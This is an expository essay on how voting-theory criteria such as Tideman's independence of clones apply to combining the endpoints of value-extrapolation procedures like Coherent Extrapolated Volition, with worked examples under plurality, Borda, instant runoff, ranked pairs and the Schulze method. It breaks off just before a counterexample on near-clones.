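# Clone independence and near-duplicate endpoints in the aggregation of extrapolated values

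## Extrapolated values, endpoints and two kinds of duplicate

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person, a group or a moral view would value with better information and more reflection. Some philosophers use the idea to explain how people can be wrong about what is good for them, and some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed it as a way to decide what a very powerful system should aim at. An extrapolation procedure starts from, for instance, a person's present opinions, goes through a series of steps and stops at some set of values. One execution from a given start is a *run*, and the set of values at which it stops is an *endpoint*. Different runs can stop at different endpoints. Anyone who wants a single answer then has to combine them, and voting theory is largely about such problems.

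Duplicates are an old problem in voting theory. Two similar candidates can split their supporters, so that both lose to a third whom most voters like less. Under other rules, a party can gain by running several similar candidates. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, proposed a test for this. *Clones* are options that every voter ranks next to each other, and a voting rule passes the test, roughly, if adding or removing a clone doesn't change which side wins. Tideman had elections in mind, but the same question comes up for extrapolated values, since many runs may stop in almost the same place and one value system may come in several versions.

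### From a person to an endpoint

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but in a sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this his "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the fact he is missing. Working this out takes almost no extrapolation. It takes much more if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is what an AI's code should look like. Someone then has to specify what Fred learns, how long he thinks and how far he may change along the way. Yudkowsky calls the whole transformation "the dynamic". Its input is knowledge about Fred, perhaps down to the state of his brain, and its output is a construal of what he would want. Calling a transformation a dynamic doesn't guarantee that its output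 is meaningful, since, as Yudkowsky points out, one could also picture Fred as a potted plant and decode the waving of the leaves.

For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposed looking for what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more changes Fred's choice from box A to box B. Thinking faster gives him the simple plan he would otherwise have needed another week to find. Being more the person he wishes to be can remove a desire altogether. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to outgrow hatred, and that a Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is no part of Fred's volition. Growing up together adds people's influence on one another.

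Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, treats the same idea as a thesis in metaethics, the study of what claims about value amount to. On the view he examines, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would desire or endorse it after some idealization procedure. There is no independent truth about value for the procedure to track, and its result determines what is valuable for that person. Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is stored in a fixed slot in its program. Engineers could make Clippy cleverer and then look in the slot to check that the goal had survived. Human beings have no such slot, so the procedure has to make coherent values out of a tangle of beliefs, habits and desires.

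On the view Carlsmith describes, nobody can settle a disagreement between two runs by asking which came closer to the person's true values. If there were true values to discover, many runs would be like repeated measurements of one length, and we could use statistics to decide how to treat their endpoints.

### Why one run is not enough

Yudkowsky expected runs to differ, which he called "spread". A person may predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one, depending on quantum events, unknown facts or a computation too long to carry out. The same holds for larger matters, and he remarks that different "Everett branches" of Fred (the diverging histories of one interpretation of quantum mechanics) would probably write different AIs. He therefore wanted the process to extrapolate a range of possibilities. A single run gives one point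 in that range, and many runs or an equivalent calculation are needed to see how the possibilities are distributed.

Carlsmith's reason has more to do with the order of experiences. Even if a person will eventually read every book and have every experience, reading a certain novel early may lead to a very different endpoint from reading it late. In his everyday example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into crypto, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Idealized lives may be just as contingent. Imagining the fully informed person directly, without the process, does not remove the worry, because several equally qualified candidates for that person might value very different things.

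Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for handling differing endpoints was to act where extrapolated wishes agree and to leave options open where they do not. Agreement in his sense depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. He also allowed that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, and he warned against forcing an answer in that case. These rules are a sketch, whose status he revised within the essay itself, and restatements have come closer to an ordinary vote. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI acts on what most existing humans, once extrapolated, would predictably want in common. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* describes a version, which it traces to 2016, where extrapolated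 delegates for billions of people negotiate and vote.

Carlsmith mentions averaging between idealized selves, picking one at random, and having them vote or negotiate. He sees this as circular, because choosing a voting rule is itself a question of value on which the selves may disagree. But he does not think the circularity makes all procedures equal. People who cannot agree on the best rule may still all reject one that makes everybody lose horribly. Tideman's criterion is useful in a similarly limited way, because it gives grounds for rejecting some rules but does not identify the best one.

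The number of endpoints matters once they vote. Carlsmith considers a stipulation that what is valuable for you is whatever ten copies of you would want after a thousand years of thought, with further copies to check each step. He asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, and objects that any stopping place looks arbitrary. The problem gets worse if the copies vote, because the arbitrary number of copies then also determines how much influence they have.

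### Where duplicates come from

The simplest source of duplicates is repetition. If a procedure is run a thousand times on the same person, with a different random seed each time or the same books in a different order, most of the runs may stop at or near the same place. How many do so depends partly on the person and partly on how many runs somebody chose to do. Yudkowsky saw a related danger in his own scheme. If programmers may look at an outcome, reject it and try again with a changed definition, they gain influence with every attempt. He would allow them three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen. He reserved the word "gerrymandering" for a programmer who searches the acceptable solutions for one that suits that programmer alone especially well. When all the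 outcomes go into a vote, influence can come from multiplying outcomes rather than selecting among them.

Duplicates also arise when extrapolations from different starting points converge. People who begin far apart may come to agree as they learn more, and Yudkowsky hoped this would happen a good deal. He wrote that members of feuding nations hate each other, so their wishes cancel out, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes add up. He also considered that different initial definitions of volition might either converge on essentially the same endpoint or fall into different attractors (states that draw in everything starting near them). Forty endpoints in one spot look like agreement if they come from forty people, but much less so if they come from forty runs on one person, even though the list of endpoints is identical. How many times such an endpoint should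 count is a separate dispute.

Sometimes the duplicates come from the way somebody wrote the list, not from repetition or convergence. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, has versions that differ over what welfare is and over whether its total or its average matters. One author might list it as a single value system and another as six. If a view contains a number, such as the weight of animal welfare against human welfare, each setting of that number gives a separate variant, so the list can grow without limit even though nobody's values change.

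### Two roles for an endpoint

An endpoint can be an *option* that the aggregation rule may choose. If the rule chooses it, people (or a machine) act on its values. An endpoint can also be a *delegate*, which helps make the choice by voting or bargaining.

A moral theory or endpoint can be represented among the voters without being an option, and vice versa. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009) describes an imaginary parliament to which moral theories send delegates in proportion to their probability. The delegates bargain and vote over what to do, so the theories are represented among the voters, but the options are actions. If everyone alive today voted on which of five endpoints to adopt, the endpoints would be options but not voters.

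Copying an option adds a line to each ballot, whereas copying a delegate adds another ballot with the same options. Tideman's criterion covers only copied options. It compares an election that has a clone on the ballot with the same election without the clone, keeping the voters and their rankings of the remaining options fixed.

One other property in Tideman's paper does concern the number of ballots. A rule is *homogeneous* if repeating the entire list of ballots, any finite number of times, leaves the set of winners unchanged. This doesn't cover a hundred extra runs from one favoured start, because they multiply only one view, while repeating the list multiplies every view by the same factor. A theorist of ordinary elections wouldn't want a rule that ignored such an increase either, since a candidate who gains supporters ought to do better. A voting rule can therefore pass Tideman's test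 in full and still let the outcome depend on which start somebody ran most often.

### A hundred runs and five endpoints

Suppose someone runs an extrapolation procedure 100 times and the runs stop at five endpoints. Three of these, A1, A2 and A3, are near-duplicates, versions of one view that differ only slightly. The other two, B and C, are distinct views. Each run contributes one *ballot*, a ranking of all the options from best to worst, without ties, by the values the run ended with. Runs that stop at the same endpoint contribute identical ballots.

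| Endpoint of the run | Runs | Ballot, best option first | Ballot with A1, A2 and A3 merged into A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 22 | A1, A2, A3, B, C | A, B, C |
| A2 | 20 | A2, A1, A3, B, C | A, B, C |
| A3 | 18 | A3, A1, A2, B, C | A, B, C |
| B | 25 | B, C, A1, A2, A3 | B, C, A |
| C | 15 | C, B, A1, A2, A3 | C, B, A |

In the merged version, 60 ballots rank the options A, B, C, another 25 rank them B, C, A, and 15 rank them C, B, A. Each endpoint in this case is an option, and each run is a delegate. Merging the A endpoints reduces the number of options from five to three and leaves 100 ballots. Adding 60 runs that stop at A1, A2 and A3 in the same proportions would instead keep all five options and raise the number of ballots to 160. An A endpoint would then be on top of 120 ballots, which is 75 per cent of the total, up from 60 per cent.

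All 100 ballots rank A1, A2 and A3 consecutively, so the three exactly meet Tideman's definition of clones, despite small differences in content. This also makes them easy to merge into a single option A. If some ballot had B between A1 and A2, whoever merged them would have to decide whether to put A above or below B. B and C are also next to each other on every ballot, so they are clones too, although they are not versions of one view. The definition depends only on the ballots, not on what the options contain or why the voters ranked them together.

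Voting theorists call the full list of ballots a *preference profile*, and many voting rules need only a summary of it. The *pairwise margin* of one option over another is the number of ballots that rank the first above the second, minus the number that rank them the other way round:

m(x, y) = (ballots with x above y) − (ballots with y above x)

In the example, the 60 runs that stop at an A endpoint and the 25 that stop at B all rank B above C, and the 15 that stop at C rank C above B. The margin of B over C is 85 − 15 = 70, and that of C over B is −70. Tideman arranges these margins in a square table, the "matrix of majorities", with a row and a column for each option.

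A *Condorcet winner* is an option with a positive margin over every other option, so it would win a two-way vote against any of them. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who Tideman says was apparently the first to suggest that a voting rule should choose such an option whenever there is one. Tideman calls such an option "dominant". A profile can have at most one Condorcet winner, because two options cannot both beat each other, and it may have none. Suppose three ballots rank the options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two ballots put x above y, two put y above z, and two put z above x, so each option beats one rival and loses to the other, always by a margin of 1. A rule based on pairwise margins then needs some further instruction to choose a winner.

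## How voting rules treat duplicated options

Tideman opens his 1987 paper with an election that he won at age twelve. He was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, and after a quick calculation he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If all of Charlotte's voters had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

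### What the criterion requires

Clones stand next to each other on every ballot. In Tideman's full definition, a clone set must also have at least two members and leave out at least one option, and no voter may rank an outside option level with any of its members. Michelle and Charlotte form a clone set if each girl's voters put the other second. A voting rule is independent of clones when two conditions hold:

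1. A member of a clone set wins if and only if some member still wins after one of them leaves the ballot.
2. An option outside the clone set wins if and only if it still wins after any one of the clones leaves the ballot.

The first condition allows the winner to change within the set. The second prevents it from changing between options outside the set, so adding a copy of B must not change the winner from A to C.

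One clone set can contain another. In the example with 100 runs, the three A endpoints form a clone set, and so do A1 and A2 on their own. A2 and A3 do not, because the 20 runs that stop at A2 rank A1 between them.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a more demanding condition. In one common form, it requires that removing a losing option never change the winner. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, describe clone independence as a weakening of this kind of consistency, and they settle for the weaker condition because majority preferences can be cyclic. Suppose again that three ballots rank the options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, and that a rule picks x. If y is removed, z beats x by two ballots to one. The same problem arises if the rule picks y or z, so any rule that follows the majority when two options are left must violate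 the stronger condition. Clone independence does not apply to this case because no two options are adjacent on every ballot.

Zavist and Tideman defend the criterion with a spatial picture. Voters place the options in a space of attributes, and if every voter sees two options at the same point, no voter will rank a third between them. A good rule should then pick a location, regardless of how many options are there. They acknowledge that the reverse inference is weaker, since options may be far apart and still never be separated if no voter has the preferences that would separate them. B and C in the example are such a pair. There are only five different ballots among the 100, so such pairs are probably more common here than in a large electorate with varied opinions.

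### The hundred runs under different rules

The table shows the results of several rules on the example, first with the three A endpoints merged into one option and then with all three on the ballot.

| Rule | A1, A2 and A3 merged into A | A1, A2 and A3 separate |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A wins: A 60, B 25, C 15 | B wins: B 25, A1 22, A2 20, A3 18, C 15 |
| Borda | B wins: B 125, A 120, C 55 | A1 wins: A1 282, A2 222, B 205, A3 156, C 135 |
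| Instant runoff | A wins with 60 first places | A1 wins the last round, 60 to 40 |
| Copeland, ranked pairs, Schulze | A wins, beating B and C by 60 to 40 each | A1 wins, beating every other option |
| Randomly drawn ballot | A 60%, B 25%, C 15% | A side 60% (22, 20 and 18), B 25%, C 15% |

Plurality counts only first places. The A view has 60, enough to win easily if one option gets them all. When three versions of A split them 22, 20 and 18, B wins with 25. This effect, which is also how Tideman became treasurer, is called *vote splitting*.

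The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, so the total number of points grows with the number of options. Separating the A endpoints raises A1's score because most ballots, including the 40 from runs that stopped at B or C, rank A2 and A3 below it. This is *teaming*: A1 benefits from the presence of inferior versions of itself. B wins the merged election through the same effect, because 85 ballots rank its clone C below it. Without C, A beats B by 60 points to 40.

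Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022) show in *Obvious Independence of Clones* that teaming can overturn any Borda victory between two options, given enough clones of the loser and at least one voter who prefers it. Suppose that P of N ballots rank b above a, and that someone adds Q clones of b, which every ballot ranks immediately below b. Then b scores NQ + P points and a scores (N − P)(Q + 1), so b wins when Q exceeds N/P − 2. If 38 of 100 ballots favour b, one clone is enough. If only one ballot does, b needs 99 clones, which somebody could produce by varying one number in a moral view. A modified form of the Borda rule takes account of similarity between options.

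Under approval voting, voters approve as many options as they like. If every voter who approves one version of an option also approves the others, the number of versions has no effect. But Tideman points out that voters may approve only their first choice, and the result is then the same as under plurality.

Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice gives the A side a 60 per cent chance of winning, whether its versions are listed as one option or separately. Listing them separately only divides that chance among them. Whether anyone would want to settle such a matter by lot has little to do with clones.

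### Crowding, and why no points scale works

The rules in the fourth row of the table all choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. A is the Condorcet winner in the merged election and A1 is the Condorcet winner in the other, so the example hardly tests these rules. They differ when majority preferences form a cycle.

Copeland's rule scores each option by the number of others it beats head to head. With the circular ballots relabeled as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each option beats one other, so all three tie. Suppose B is replaced by two versions, B1 and B2, and every ballot ranks B1 just above B2. A then beats both versions, B1 beats B2 and C, B2 beats C, and C beats only A. A and B1 now tie with two wins each, and C is no longer among the winners, although it is not a clone of anything. Social choice theorists call this *crowding*: copies of one option change how two others compare.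 With six ballots, two of each kind, half could rank B2 above B1, so that the two versions tie. A would then win alone, because it beats both versions of B and every other option has only one win.

Clones can also affect how ties are broken. If every tied option has the same chance of winning, each extra clone in the tie gives the clones another chance to win. Tideman's remedy is to draw a ballot at random and choose the tied option it ranks highest.

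Plurality and Borda are both *scoring rules*, which award a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. Plurality suffers from splitting and Borda from teaming, and no scale in between balances the two. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer prove in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* that only trivial scoring rules are independent of clones, even if the scale may change with the number of options. Trivial rules give every position the same points, so all options always tie.

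They begin by excluding rules that are trivial for some numbers of options and not for others. One ballot is enough for this, because adding a clone can take the election from a size at which everything ties to one at which something loses, or the reverse. They then show that a rule that passes could give points only for first place (x, say) and last place (y), with nothing for the positions between. Two possibilities remain:

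- If x and y do not cancel out, arrange the ballots in a circle so that every option comes first twice and last twice. All of them tie. Replace one option with two clones that divide its positions evenly, and each clone scores x + y while every other option scores 2x + 2y, which breaks the tie.
- If y = −x, with x positive, let two ballots begin a, b and two begin b, a, with further options below. The two tie for first. Clone a, and each version of it gets one first place against b's two, so b wins alone.

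Freeman and colleagues think clone independence matters more for plans than for politicians, who are hard to copy. In their example, a robot has to cross a shallow stream by putting on rain boots or walking to a bridge. Someone may list the boots plan twice, once with the left boot first and once with the right, and this duplication can change the decision under a scoring rule. A list of value systems is much more like a list of plans, because writing down another version takes almost no effort.

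### Instant runoff

Instant runoff, which Tideman calls the alternative vote and others call the single transferable vote, counts each ballot for its highest-ranked remaining option. It removes the option with the fewest ballots, transfers each of those ballots to its next remaining option, and repeats until some option holds a majority.

With five options in the example, the first count is B 25, A1 22, A2 20, A3 18 and C 15. C drops out and its ballots pass to B, which then has 40. A3 drops out next, and its 18 ballots pass to A1, which also has 40. Then A2 drops out and its 20 ballots pass to A1, which beats B 60 to 40.

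No ballot ranks an outsider between two clones, so when one clone is eliminated, its ballots pass to another clone as long as one remains. The clone set and each outsider therefore keep their totals. Splitting support among clones may eliminate some of them early, but it can't eliminate the wrong outsider, because an outsider with fewer ballots than every clone also has fewer than all the clones together. The last remaining clone holds exactly the ballots that an undivided option would have held.

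Instant runoff does poorly in other respects, since it can eliminate a Condorcet winner. Suppose 40 ballots rank x, y, z, another 35 rank z, y, x, and 25 rank y, x, z. Option y beats x by 60 to 40 and z by 65 to 35, but it has the fewest first places and is eliminated in the first round. An endpoint that most runs rank as an acceptable second best can be eliminated in the same way.

The rule is also not *monotonic*, so extra support can make a winner lose. (Tideman's term for monotonicity is "non-negative responsiveness".) Suppose 39 ballots rank x, y, z, another 35 rank y, z, x, and 26 rank z, x, y. Option z drops out and x wins by 65 to 35. If ten of the 35 ballots move x from last place to first, changing nothing else, the first count becomes x 49, z 26, y 25. Then y drops out, its ballots pass to z, and z beats x by 51 to 49.

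This is hard to avoid by changing the rule slightly. Freeman and colleagues study the family of rules that repeatedly drop the option with the lowest score on some points scale. Under mild assumptions, instant runoff is the only one whose complete ranking is independent of clones. They also cite Smith's 1973 result that no rule in this family is monotonic. They don't know whether any other rule in the family is independent of clones when only the winner is considered.

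### Ranked pairs

Tideman wanted a rule without these two defects, and most of his paper is about the one he found. *Ranked pairs* uses only the pairwise margins:

1. List all pairs of options in order of their margins, the largest first.
2. Go down the list and fix each pair in the order that the majority prefers, but skip any pair that contradicts the orders already fixed.
3. Elect the option at the top of the resulting ranking.

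One of his examples has 27 voters and five options, v, w, x, y and z, where v, w and x are clones. The clones form a cycle in which v beats w by 9 votes, w beats x by 11, and x beats v by 7. Of the other two options, y beats z by 5. Each clone beats y by 3 and loses to z by 1.

*Minimax*, a simpler rule, elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Its winner here depends on the number of clones. The worst defeats of v, w and x are by 7, 9 and 11, all against other clones, while y's is by 3, so y wins. Without v on the ballot, w's worst defeat is its loss by 1 to z, so w wins.

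Ranked pairs places w above x and v above w, then skips x over v because it contradicts those two. Next it places y above z and all three clones above y, so it also skips the narrow victories of z over the clones. The ranking is v, w, x, y, z. If v leaves the ballot, w wins, so a clone still wins. The large margins between clones affect only the order of the clones. Every clone has the same margin against a given outsider, so the pairs between the clones and that outsider are tied in the list. Normally the rule fixes or skips them together, and no outsider ends up between two clones.

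The word "normally" is needed because Tideman could prove the result only if no pair was tied and no two margins were equal, apart from the equalities that clones produce automatically. His original rule dealt with equal margins by trying every possible order, and an option was a winner if any order put it first. He looked for a counterexample, found none, and conjectured that the rule passed in general.

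Zavist and Tideman found the counterexample two years later. It has nine voters and seven options: a, b, its clone b′, c, d, e and f. Ten pairs have a margin of 3, so the rule may take them in any order. Option f beats a by 3, and a can win only if the rule skips this pair. That happens if the rule has already fixed a chain from a through d, e and b′ down to f, which puts b′ near the bottom. But c also beats a, by 1, and the rule skips that pair only if it has already fixed a above b and b above c, which puts b near the top. The two clones can fill these two positions, but if b′ leaves the ballot, b can't fill both, and a is no longer among the winners.

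Zavist and Tideman's repair uses one voter's ballot to break ties. Pairs with equal margins enter the list according to that ballot, first by the higher-ranked member of each pair and then by the lower-ranked one. The chosen voter ranks clones next to each other, as every voter does, so the tie-break treats b and b′ the same way relative to each outsider. Zavist and Tideman prove that the rule is then independent of clones in every case.

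The new problem is how to choose that voter. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta et al., 2025) compares the versions of the rule. The original treats all voters equally, but it fails the criterion, and finding all its winners is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The repaired version meets the criterion and is easy to compute, but it lets one voter break the ties. A compromise is to let each voter break the ties in turn and accept every option that wins at least once. This treats voters equally and is still independent of clones, though it may return several winners. Equal margins are probably rare among hundreds of runs with varied ballots, but they matter more if only a handful of delegates vote.

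Tideman notes that people may also dislike how ranked pairs honours a pair with margin m even if this means violating any number of pairs with margin m − 1. He believes that a rule based only on margins probably needs this feature to be independent of clones. He thinks minimax might be good enough for most electorates, because it fails clone independence only when three or more clones form a cycle, and then only under further conditions that he considers very improbable. That judgement is about elections with a few candidates. A procedure that produces dozens of versions of one view gives cycles many more chances to occur, and whoever writes the list could create one on purpose.

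### The Schulze method

Markus Schulze published another rule of this kind in 2010. It represents each option as a point and draws an arrow from the winner to the loser of every pair, labeled with the margin of victory. (Some versions use the number of ballots on the winning side instead.) A path from one option to another follows the arrows, and its strength is the smallest number on any arrow along it. Option p ranks above q if the strongest path from p to q is stronger than the strongest path back, and the option with nothing above it wins.

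In Tideman's election with 27 voters, z beats v directly by 1, and no path from z to v is stronger than that. The path from v through y to z has arrows of 3 and 5, so its strength is 3 and v ranks above z. The strongest path from v to w has strength 9, and the strongest path back, through x, has strength 7. So the method elects v, and without v it elects w.

Schulze proved that his method is independent of clones. The main reason is that extra clones never create a stronger connection between two outsiders, or between an outsider and the clone set. If a path enters the clone set, passes through several clones and comes out again, any single clone could replace them all, because the arrow into the set has the same strength for every clone, and so does the arrow out. Dropping the arrows between the clones can't weaken the path.

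The method satisfies the Condorcet condition and is monotonic, so in theory it has fewer drawbacks than instant runoff, but its results are hard to follow. Berker and colleagues made this complaint precise in 2022 by asking whether people can see that clones make no difference. A candidate who doesn't believe it may withdraw unnecessarily. They based their approach on a distinction that the economist Shengwu Li drew between auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, honest bidding is the best strategy, but seeing this takes some hypothetical reasoning. In an auction where the price rises on a clock, a bidder can tell at each moment whether to stay in.

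A rule is *obviously independent of clones* if somebody can carry it out as a "clocked election", which eliminates options one at a time, and the election meets two conditions. First, at every round, deleting the surplus clones from the list of eliminated options must give a list that would also have come up if those clones had never stood. Second, an observer who sees the record so far, but can do almost no computing, must be unable to name a further loser with certainty. Without the second condition, every clone-independent rule would qualify, because somebody could compute the whole result in advance and then announce the losers slowly.

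Instant runoff meets Berker and colleagues' conditions because it already works in rounds. Ranked pairs also meets them, at least when there are no ties, because an option can't win once the rule has fixed another above it. The Schulze method fails. Once the path strengths are known, each comparison immediately identifies a loser, but the method doesn't set an order for the comparisons, and Berker and colleagues show that no order meets all their conditions. Their definition has several parts, and a different formal definition of "obvious" might classify the rules differently. Under a rule that meets their definition, the count doesn't have to restart if a clone is removed partway through.

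### Which clone wins

Clone independence allows any member of the winning set to win. The choice of member may not matter much for the three A endpoints, because they differ only slightly. Here the rules also happen to pick A1, which 80 ballots rank above A2 and 82 rank above A3. The choice matters more for B and C, which are different views.

In a 2025 paper, Berker and colleagues give an example where instant runoff picks the less popular of two clones, a1 and a2. Three voters rank the options a1, a2, b, c; two rank them a2, a1, b, c; four rank them b, c, a2, a1; and three rank them c, a2, a1, b. Option a2 has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and a1 goes on to win, although nine of the twelve voters prefer a2 to a1.

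*Composition consistency*, which Laffond and colleagues introduced in 1996, rules this out. It requires that applying a rule once to the full ballots give the same result as applying it in two steps, first to the clone sets, with each set merged into one option, and then within each winning set, using only the ballots' rankings of its members. This must hold for every way of dividing the options into clone sets, where a single option may count as a set of its own. Any rule that meets this condition is also independent of clones.

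The Schulze method fails because its paths between two clones may run through other options. Suppose 6 voters rank the options b, c, a, d; 5 rank them d, c, b, a; 2 rank them a, d, b, c; and 2 rank them a, d, c, b. The clones are b and c, and b beats c by 8 to 7. But the path from c through a and d to b has strength 3, and an equally strong path runs from b to c, so the two clones tie even though b wins the direct comparison.

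Ranked pairs with one voter as tie-breaker passes. One version of the uncovered set also passes. This rule keeps every option that no rival both beats and, in a certain sense, covers, but it picks a single winner only when there is a Condorcet winner. The compromise version of ranked pairs, in which every voter takes a turn at breaking ties, fails.

Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that returns complete rankings can be composition-consistent and also treat all voters equally. Two ballots are enough to show the conflict, one ranking a, b, c and the other c, b, a. If a and b are taken as the clone set, they tie with each other and, as a group, with c, so the rule must return the rankings abc, bac, cab and cba. If b and c are taken as the clone set, the rule must instead return abc, acb, bca and cba. These sets differ, so no rule can meet both requirements. The problem arises from ties,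 and Berker and colleagues note that an odd number of voters avoids it.

In a footnote, they describe composition consistency as identical to their earlier notion of obvious independence. But by their own results, instant runoff has the earlier property and fails composition consistency, so it is safer to treat the two as different conditions. The 2025 paper connects composition consistency with obviousness in another way. If a rule is composition consistent, the count can proceed from larger clone sets to smaller ones, and candidates need not say whether they are running until their own group has won. Any candidate can then see that running does the group no harm.

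The same idea can repair other rules. Berker and colleagues arrange the clone sets of an election in a tree and apply a given rule at each branching, starting at the top. With plurality and the 100 runs, the A options together first beat the pair of B and C by 60 to 40. Then A1 and A2 together beat A3 by 82 to 18, and A1 beats A2 by 80 to 20. The repaired rule is composition-consistent and keeps any of several properties the original has, including treating voters equally and electing Condorcet winners. It can lose monotonicity, because moving an option on one ballot may change the tree.

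In 1987 Tideman considered a cruder version of this repair, in which officials first look for clones, hold a contest among them and pass only the winner on to the main election. He rejected it as incoherent because the outcome changes abruptly at the "ragged edges" where a set of options stops being a clone set. The tree has the same weakness. If just one of the 22 runs at A1 ranked the options A1, B, A2, A3, C, the five would contain no clone sets, and repaired plurality would elect B, with 25 first places to A1's 22.

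## When two endpoints are almost but not exactly alike

One unusual ballot among the 100 runs can destroy every clone set in the example, and Tideman's criterion then no longer applies to A1 and A2. Large elections almost never contain exact clones, because among thousands of voters somebody will rank an outsider between any two candidates. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proves that the rules that ignore exact clones do not in general ignore near-duplicates, but finds that on real ballots they usually do.

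### Measuring a near miss

Delemazure measures in two ways how far a pair of options is from being clones. Let σ(x) be the position of option x on a ballot, counting from the top, and let n be the number of ballots.

- *α-deletion clones* are adjacent on all but a share α of the ballots, so deleting that share would leave exact clones: α = (number of ballots with |σ(x) − σ(y)| > 1) / n.
- *β-swap clones* would become adjacent everywhere after an average of β swaps of neighbouring options per ballot: β = (sum over all ballots of |σ(x) − σ(y)| − 1) / n.

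Both numbers are 0 for exact clones. They also agree whenever there are only three options, since a ballot can then put at most one option between the other two.

With more options, α and β can give very different results. In Delemazure's example, ten voters rank 100 options, a1 to a100. Five voters begin a2, a1, a3, four begin a1, a2, a3, and the tenth begins a1, a3 and ranks a2 last. Nine voters rank a1 and a2 next to each other, so α is 0.1 for this pair. But the tenth voter puts 98 options between them, which makes β 9.8. For a1 and a3, both measures are 0.4, because four voters put a2 between them and each of those ballots needs one swap to make them adjacent. So a1 is closest to a2 by α, but much closer to a3 by β.

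α is the safer measure if the tenth ballot came from a run that went wrong, since one run can never add more than 1/n to it. But if the ballot came from a serious moral view on which the difference between a1 and a2 matters enormously, α hides the most important disagreement.

*Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure that depends only on the worst ballot. A set of options is a *q-approximate clone* if no ballot puts more than q outsiders among the set's members. The smallest such q is 98 for a1 and a2, and 1 for a1 and a3. All of these measures use only ballots, whereas *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) treats options as near-duplicates when their content is similar.

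The values of α and β expected by chance depend only on the number of options, m. A ballot has m − 1 adjacent pairs out of m(m − 1)/2, so the average α over all pairs is always (m − 2)/m, whatever the voters think. The average β is (m − 2)/3. With five options, the average α is 0.6. In the example with 100 runs, A1 and A2 are exact clones, A2 and A3 have an α of 0.38, and A1 and A3 have an α of 0.62, slightly worse than average. Yet the three together form an exact clone set. A1 and A3 score badly only because A2 so often stands between them, and a measure for pairs doesn't reflect this.

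### A conflict on 21 ballots

A rule is *independent of α-deletion clones* if it treats every pair within that α the way Tideman's criterion treats exact clones. In particular, if one member of the pair wins and is then removed, the other must win. Delemazure defines independence of β-swap clones in the same way. He proves that no rule that follows the majority when only two options are left has either property, for any α or β above 0.

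Take 21 ballots:

- 10 ballots rank the options a, b, c.
- 10 ballots rank them c, b, a.
- 1 ballot ranks them a, c, b.

All 21 ballots rank b and c next to each other, so b and c are exact clones. On 20 of the 21, a and b are also next to each other, which gives them an α of 1/21, or about 0.05. Now every possible winner leads to a contradiction:

- If a wins, remove it. Its near-clone b should win instead, but c beats b by 11 to 10.
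- If b wins, remove it. Its clone c should win instead, but a beats c by 11 to 10.
- If c wins, remove it. Its clone b should win instead, but a beats b by 11 to 10.

Replacing each 10 with k ballots makes α equal to 1/(2k + 1), which can be arbitrarily small, while every majority is still one vote wide. Instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze method all elect a here, so they fail in the first of these cases. Delemazure isn't very surprised by this. The odd ballot ranks a first and b last, and it may be too much to expect b to inherit a victory that depended on that ballot.

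Option b is between a and c on every ballot except one. If that ballot had been a, b, c, then a and b would be exact clones, as would b and c. There would be no conflict, because a would beat b, b would beat c, and b would win if a were removed. When two exact clone pairs share a member, that member is between the other two on every ballot, but this need not hold for near-clones.

Extrapolated values could easily produce longer chains. Suppose a moral view has 101 variants that differ only in the weight they give animal welfare, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Neighbouring variants are almost the same, but the two at the ends may disagree about most of what matters. A rule that merged every neighbouring pair would merge all 101. To avoid this, the chain has to be cut somewhere, and the two variants on either side of the cut will be as similar as any two that stay together.

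The conflict arises only when contests are very close. An outsider can fare differently against a and b only on ballots that rank it between them, and each such ballot changes the difference between the two margins by 2. If a share α of n ballots rank any outsider between a and b, their margins against each outsider differ by at most 2αn. So if a beats every outsider by more than 2αn, b beats them all too, and any rule that elects Condorcet winners will elect b if a is removed. In the example with 100 runs, A1 beats both B and C by 20, so nine runs could rank an outsider between A1 and A2 without causing the conflict.

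### Asking that only one of the two be removable

Delemazure then tries a weaker requirement. A rule is *weakly independent* of near-clones if at least one member of each pair can be removed without changing whether any outsider wins or whether either member of the pair wins. On the 21 ballots, a still wins when b is removed. The weaker requirement rules out cases where each of two similar options would win without the other but both lose when both are included. It allows y to make x lose as long as y would lose without x.

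With four or more options, instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze method fail even this, again for every α and β above 0. Here is Delemazure's counterexample for instant runoff, with 101 ballots:

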